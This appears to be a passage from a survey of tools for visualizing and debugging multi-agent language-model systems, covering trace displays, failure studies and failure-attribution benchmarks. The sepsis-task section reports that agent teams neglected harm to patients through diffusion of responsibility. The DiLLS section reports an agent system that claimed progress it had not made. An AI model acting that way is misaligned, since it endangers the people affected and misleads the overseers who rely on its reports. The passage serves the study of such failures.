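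VAC-CNN also uses a t-SNE projection to map the 1,000 classes for each model, based on the distances between them. Two classes are closer together when the model assigns more probability to one for photographs of the other. If photographs of ladybugs receive an average probability of 0.04 for "leaf beetle", and photographs of leaf beetles receive 0.06 for "ladybug", the distance is the average of 1 − 0.04 and 1 − 0.06, which is 0.95.

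Comparison tools help users choose a model to work alone, but the models they compare never pass anything to one another, and the best single model may be the wrong choice for a system. The help service could use a second classifier that is right on 90 per cent of short passages and 85 per cent of long ones. It scores five points lower than the first classifier on the short test passages. In the system, it would correctly answer 270 questions with short passages and 510 with long ones, for a total of 78 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the first classifier. A comparison tool would show this advantage only if it used the passages that the retriever returns.

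### Failures in what agents pass on

The worked example is invented, but studies of real multi-agent systems have found failures of the same general kind. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for teams of language-model agents. A trace is the recorded sequence of messages and actions of a running system. They sorted the failures into 14 types and three broad categories:

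| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% |
| Checking of the result | 23.5% |

In one case, an agent handling phone functions had information about what kind of username a login required but did not pass it to the supervising agent, which kept using the wrong kind. Inspecting the phone agent alone would have shown that it had the right information, but the failure was in the communication between the two agents.

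Not all of these failures come from interaction, since an agent that disregards a clear instruction could do the same when working alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links the three categories to the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents and the criteria for accepting the result. On this reading, about a third of the failures clearly arose at handoffs. The percentages are approximate because a language model labelled most of the traces. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports high agreement among the people who developed the categories from 150 traces.

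When Cemri and colleagues changed a system's design but kept the same language model, its results improved by up to 15.6 per cent. This supports their argument that better models alone will not solve the problem, though their traces came from models that are now old.

Handoffs between components can also fail for trivial reasons. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which one step requires a model to list the agents to recruit in a set format. On two of three benchmarks, more than half of the failures were format errors, which left the system with no final answer. The researchers chose this case because its results were unusual, and it used a fairly small model. It still shows why a tool for such systems should display the messages between components as well as the reasoning inside them.

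### The same model alone and in a team

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with newer models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, with each coder responsible for one part of the program. All the agents ran on the same model, so any difference in the results must come from how the work was organized or from chance.

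In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, the program would have to treat at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445. The researchers designed the goals to conflict and measured safety by the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

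The team's safety score was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Single-agent tests would not have predicted these differences.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A coder who works on one module may never test the finished program, or may notice that it misses patients and treat this as someone else's task. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. A regression then estimated how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, before and after accounting for these three behaviours:

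| Arrangement | Gain in safety score | Gain after accounting for the behaviours | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 12.0 points | 62% |

These figures combine all five models, so the single agent's advantage is smaller than the 59 points for Mythos Preview. The safety lead was a coder allowed to change any part of the program to make it safe. The document set out the safety requirements for everyone, and seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious.

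The 84 per cent figure is uncertain, partly because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to the number of sepsis cases each program had missed. This could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The researchers also observed the three behaviours instead of assigning them at random, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the result. The safety lead role provides better evidence because the researchers assigned it, and it raised the score, although its effect varied between models.

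A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave weaker support. Teams again did worse, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, so diffusion of responsibility may be more or less common in other models.

The weights were the same in both arrangements, so a visual analytics tool that maps the features Mythos Preview has learned would produce the same map for the single agent and for every member of the team. Recording activations during the task might show that a coder had represented the danger to patients and set it aside. The user would still have to follow the other eight agents to find out whether any of them dealt with it.

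### Drawing the whole system as one graph

Any pipeline can be treated as a larger graph. Once a run has finished, each call to a component can be a node, with an edge from each result to the call that used it. The edges only run forward in time, so even a system with feedback becomes a directed acyclic graph, as a recurrent network does when unrolled. DGMTracker shows that a joint display of two networks can work when both are fully accessible.

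The most obvious difficulty is the size of the graph. If nine agents each call a language model 50 times, the full graph contains 450 copies of that model. Even with a model as small as BERT, which has 5,698 operations, the graph would contain about 2.6 million operations. A tool could fold each call into one box, as the TensorFlow visualizer folds operations, and show the messages between boxes.

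Runs of an agent team are harder to compare than inputs to a neural network. ActiVis can average the activations of thousands of inputs because each input passes through the same nodes. Two runs of an agent team may involve different calls in a different order, so there is often nothing obvious to average. Tools that work from traces, such as DiLLS, have to organize this variation in some other way.

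The graph also has to show the right property of each handoff. In the help service, the same edge runs from the retriever to the classifier whether the passage is short or long. If the edge's colour showed the passage's length, the fault would be easy to see, but the designer would first have to know that length matters. The wiring gives little guidance on which property to show. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers cannot tell from a system's architecture alone which of the 14 types of failure to expect.

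Some failures leave no node or edge in the graph. If none of the eight coders tests the finished sepsis program, even a complete graph of their actions won't show that a test is missing. A user can notice the gap only by comparing the graph with a list of what the team should have done, or with a run in which someone tested the program.

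## What do tools built for multi-agent systems show instead?

Tools built for multi-agent systems use boxes or rows to show messages, plans, tool calls and results, where CNNVis would show neurons. Some newer tools draw a team's plan next to the trace of what its agents did. The plan is the closest thing to a list of what the agents should have done. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares an agent's trace to the execution traces that programmers use to debug ordinary software.

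Developers can record a trace even when a commercial model hides its activations, and they can read it without any tool, but its length makes this difficult. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) examines a run in which a team of five agents produced 71 messages, or 6,368 words, and gave the wrong answer to a question about baseball statistics. The developers interviewed for the paper usually saved such a log as a single text file and read through it afterwards.

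### Three layers of summary

For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems: a startup founder, two product developers and five PhD students. To diagnose a failure, they usually got an overview of what the agents had done, searched for the behaviour behind the failure, and then worked out how it fitted into the rest of the run. All eight found getting the overview mentally demanding. Some took notes and reconstructed the plan by hand, and one often had to infer whether the agents had carried out their plan, because the log didn't show this. Another warned against judging an action in isolation, since a later action may make up for one that failed.

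DiLLS, the tool they then built, summarizes a run in three layers taken from activity theory, a framework for describing human work. The activity is answering the user's query, the actions are the steps of the plan, and the operations are things that individual agents do, such as opening a web page.

The top layer is a table of plans. One query in the study asked how many more questions about dogs than about owners appeared in the first table of a 2001 article. With invented details, the first plan might look like this:

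| Action | Agents | Status | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the article | Web agent | Completed | Found its web address |
| Read the first table | Web agent, file agent | Failed | Three attempts without progress |
| Count and subtract | Coding agent | Not started | |

When the team abandons a plan and writes another, a warning icon appears between the two. Hovering over the icon shows the system's explanation of what went wrong. Clicking an entry in the progress column opens the middle layer, which lists the operations with their types and results. Clicking an operation opens the bottom layer, the original log.

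Much of this information is missing from an ordinary log, so DiLLS uses a language model to produce it. It uses structured prompts to make the system report its plan, the status of each action and whether it is making progress, and further prompts to summarize the operations afterwards. Sheng and colleagues adapted the prompts from Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft. Its orchestrator writes the plan and assigns work to four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it.

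DiLLS covers only systems with a central coordinator of this kind. A decentralized team may have no single agent that holds the whole plan. Sheng and colleagues suggest that an observer agent could infer a plan from the low-level actions, but they have not built this.

### Twelve developers and four failed runs

To test DiLLS, Sheng and colleagues recruited 12 developers of multi-agent systems. Each had 20 minutes to diagnose a failed Magentic-One run with DiLLS, and 20 minutes to diagnose a different failed run with a baseline that showed the log in chronological order. The four runs came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, and the researchers balanced which runs people saw with which tool.

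| Measure | Plain log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures found | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three reviewers of a run found | 20% | 58% |

The first two differences were significant at the 5 per cent level in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences between each person's two scores, which suits a small group in which everyone tries both tools. Participants also reported a lower workload with DiLLS on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about demands such as mental effort. The paper plots these scores but gives no averages or significance test for them.

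DiLLS helped most with two kinds of failure, impractical plans and skipped actions. Both are hard to see in a chronological log because the plan and its execution may be many messages apart. DiLLS could therefore reveal a missing test in the sepsis program, but only if the plan had included one, because otherwise the table would have no row for it.

The study's main weakness is that it had no verified list of failures to check participants' answers against. The average of 3.67 counts every failure that participants reported, and Sheng and colleagues could only ask them for supporting evidence. DiLLS itself labels some actions as failed, so three people who trust the same wrong label would agree and all be mistaken. Participants' higher confidence doesn't show that they were right either, since Kaur's data scientists were confident about charts they had misread. Nobody tried to repair the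 system, which would have shown whether the diagnoses were useful.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) used a stricter kind of test for VibeTrace, a tool that displays the traces of coding agents. Twenty people experienced with such agents answered multiple-choice questions about ten real sessions, such as where an error was or what had caused it. The paper concludes that they worked more effectively and efficiently with VibeTrace than with the agent's ordinary terminal output. Multiple-choice questions let researchers check whether a diagnosis is correct, however confident the participant is, though they can't cover everything a developer might want to know.

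### Editing a message and running the team again

AGDebugger, built by Epperson and colleagues, lets a developer edit an agent's message in the trace and run the team from there to see what would have happened. The agents also have states that cutting off the transcript wouldn't restore, such as which page the web agent has open, so AGDebugger saves every agent's state before the team processes each new message. A reset therefore also returns the browser to roughly where it was, but it can't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an e-mail.

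An overview shows each run as a column of small rectangles, one per message. Every reset adds a column with a dash at the reset point. The messages from before the reset appear fainter in the new column, so it is easy to see where the runs diverge.

In the first part of the study, six people looked for errors in two failed runs, using the full tool for one and a version without resets or the overview for the other. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but participants described the errors equally well with both. They read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before making an edit.

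In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the team to the right answer. Of their 24 edits, 14 added more specific instructions, such as telling the web agent to sort a table before reading it. Two of the eight succeeded, both by changing early messages. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether participants would have done worse by rewriting the agents' prompts and starting again.

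Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose a team of agents gets a question right in 20 per cent of runs without any edit. A developer who tries five useless edits then has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Epperson and colleagues chose questions that the team consistently got wrong, so the two successes are less likely to be luck. However, many faults appear only in some runs.

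*Repair or Resample?* (2026) warns that rerunning a whole task confuses the effect of a repair with chance variation. It recommends preserving the history before the edit and checking both whether the original fault is gone and whether the final answer is right. AGDebugger preserves the history, but the developer still has to check for the fault and repeat the run several times with and without the edit. *InconLens* (2026) presents a tool for comparing repeated runs of a centrally coordinated team to find how differences in coordination lead to different outcomes.

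### A party in a simulated town

Some multi-agent systems have no single task to fail at. *AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studied a simulated town of 25 agents. Users of the simulation want to know what each agent did and what led to it. AgentLens draws each agent as a curve, with time running left to right and location on the vertical axis. Curves come together when agents interact.

A single agent's morning contains 4,000 points in time, so the tool has to condense it. A language model describes the agent's behaviour at each point, and another model turns each description into a list of 1,536 numbers. The program then slides two neighbouring windows along the timeline and computes

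change = spread(both windows) − spread(first window) − spread(second window)

spread = n − (sum of all pairwise similarities) / n

Here n is the number of descriptions, and the similarities are cosine similarities. The sum includes each description paired with itself, and counts every other pair twice. Suppose each window contains two descriptions, and that two descriptions have a similarity of 1 if both are about sleeping or both about writing, and 0 otherwise:

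| First window | Second window | Change |
|---|---|---|
| sleep, sleep | sleep, sleep | 0 |
| sleep, sleep | sleep, write | 0.5 |
| sleep, sleep | write, write | 2 |

AgentLens places a boundary where the change peaks, in this case exactly where the agent stops sleeping and starts writing. Zooming in on a segment divides it again, so "dedicated writing" splits into smaller segments such as gathering ideas and brainstorming.

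AgentLens also looks for the causes of a behaviour, using records of which memories an agent drew on if the system logs them. Otherwise, it links an event to any earlier event with a similar enough description. In one example, an agent called Isabella planned a Valentine's Day party. A user searched for "party", found another agent, Ayesha, telling John about it, and followed a link back to an earlier conversation between Isabella and Ayesha. The log of that conversation confirmed the link. Similar wording alone would be weak evidence, since two agents might mention Valentine's Day independently. The tool could also miss a cause described in different words.

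Fourteen people compared AgentLens with a replay of the simulation and its text logs. On one question about the cause of a behaviour, AgentLens cut the average time by 72 per cent, and six of the 14 failed to answer with the replay and logs. Nine people used AgentLens to trace how a topic had spread through the town, which nearly all of them considered impossible with the replay and logs. Lu and colleagues had these answers marked, so the results are better evidence of accuracy than a count of reported failures. AgentLens scored 67.5 on the System Usability Scale, just below the usual average of 68.

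One participant also noticed an agent observing another in the next room and suggested that the developers fix this, since people can't see through walls. The fault was in the simulation's rules, so a tool for examining a single model would not have found it.

### Which passages shaped the answer

When a system retrieves documents before answering, a common question is which of them influenced the answer. *RAGViz* (Wang, He and Xiong, 2024) shows the attention from each word of the answer to each retrieved document, and it lets the user add or remove documents and compare the answers. As with single models, removing an input gives better evidence of influence than displaying attention.

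A developer of the camera maker's help service could remove a long passage and see whether the classifier's answer changes from "yes" to "no". A change would show that the classifier had used the passage. The developer could also replace the passage with a short one containing the same information to find out whether length was the problem.

Wang and colleagues report a median query time of about five seconds, which is fast enough for interactive use but doesn't show that the tool improves diagnosis. *RAGTrace* (2025) presents a later tool for finding faults in both retrieval and generation, and tests it with user studies and expert interviews. According to *FootprintRAG* (2026), users often still can't inspect and revise the steps between retrieval and generation, such as ranking passages and assembling them into the model's input.

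### What the text of a trace leaves out

Except for RAGViz, these tools treat each model as a source of text. In the baseball run, the agents often returned a famous player's statistics instead of the correct player's. The trace shows this mistake, but it can't show whether the model misread the table or fell back on a name it associated with the team.

DiLLS prompts the agents to explain their reasoning, and Sheng and colleagues describe the replies as "hidden thoughts". But the replies are also text from a language model, and may not describe the computation that produced the earlier message. One participant noticed that the system had reported progress under a new plan, although it had only found the same article as before and still couldn't extract the information. She found a real fault only because she checked the details behind this mistaken report, and concluded that the agents had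 not used the results from the old plan.

Summaries can be wrong too. If a language model summarizes 95 per cent of operations correctly, a run with 90 operations will have four or five wrong summaries on average, and one of them may describe the operation that caused the failure. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and DiLLS links every summary to the log. But the tool saves time by letting users skip most of the log, and they are least likely to check an operation marked as successful.

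The risk is greater for people who can't read a log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes explaining traces to end users, but notes earlier evidence that language models are unreliable at diagnosing agents' failures.

### Finding the agent and the step responsible

If a language model could reliably find the step that caused a failure, a tool could highlight it and spare the user much of the reading. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled with the agent and step responsible. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in only 14.2 per cent.

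Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of the benchmark. The short traces average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
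| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The exact percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short and 28 long traces. Each long trace therefore accounts for 3.6 percentage points, and the order of the models could easily change with a different sample. The gap between finding the agent and finding the step in long traces is too large to attribute to the small sample. A tool that highlighted one step in a long trace would usually highlight the wrong one, although models released since then may do better.

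Part of the difficulty is that Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of Who&When's cases. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs and details of each system's configuration. Including this information raised accuracy from 54 to 66 per cent for identifying the responsible agent and from 17 to 30 per cent for identifying the step. Allowing the method to rerun the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33 per cent.

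These results suggest that a display should show each agent's input as well as its output. In the help service, the classifier's input shows signs that the passage was too long, but its wrong "yes" does not.

Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In Magentic-One runs, the method identified 52 per cent of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run, but only 8 per cent of those in the first third. A badly divided task may cause no visible trouble until much later. This also fits the AGDebugger study, where the two successful edits were to early messages.

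People don't always agree on the decisive step either. TraceElephant's annotators initially had agreement scores of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *AgentRx* (2026) defines the critical step as the first failure the system can't recover from, and reports that the step labelled in Who&When doesn't always fit that definition. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several steps contributing to the same failure. There are often many errors to choose from. *CatchBench* (2026) describes another benchmark, TRAIL, in which people marked 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace.

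Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it, that agent is responsible. By this definition, the help service's retriever is not to blame for returning a long passage, because the classifier still gets 60 per cent of those right. The classifier is responsible for the wrong answer, but returning shorter passages might be the easier repair, so a correct attribution doesn't necessarily tell the developer what to change.

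Benchmarks can avoid disputed labels by planting the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which was built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. The responsible step is known because the same run had succeeded without the error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses only the multi-agent part of this benchmark because methods already score close to the maximum on single agents. This suggests that interaction between agents makes attribution hard, although a single planted error may still be easier to find than a natural fault with several causes.

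Tracing how results pass from step to step also helps. *DeFA* (2026) builds a graph of how an error spreads through a run, and reports a gain of 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points in accuracy at finding the faulty step on the Who&When benchmark. Accuracy fell without the graph's links. Displaying these links might help people too, but the tests involved only language models.

### Joining traces with activations

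Little work in 2026 joins a trace with the internal activity of the models that produced it. Zheng and colleagues examine the activations of a different model, one that reads the trace afterwards. They trained a probe, similar to the diagnostic classifiers for recurrent networks, to score how likely each step was to be the failing one. With Qwen 7B, a small open model, the probe found the failing step in 48 per cent of short traces, compared with 14 per cent for the best prompt. They conclude that the model has information about the failure that doesn't appear in its output.

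Another possible explanation for the gap is that the probe, which was trained on labelled traces, picked up regularities that the prompted model was not given, such as where in a run failures tend to begin. Comparing it with a probe that received only the position of each step would help separate the two explanations.

Zheng and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour. They found attention heads that tended to attend to the failing step, then used the step these heads attended to most to adjust the heads that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short traces to 30 per cent without further training, though choosing the heads also required labelled examples. Labels for individual steps are costly and often ambiguous, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes attributing failures without them.

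The probe and the adjusted heads could both improve the highlighting in a trace display, but neither shows what the orchestrator was representing when it wrote an instruction. To show that, a tool would have to record the agents' activations during the run and attach them to the messages. A developer could then click on the message that named the wrong baseball player and see whether features for the famous player had become active before the model read the table. This would work only if the developer had access to the internals of every model.
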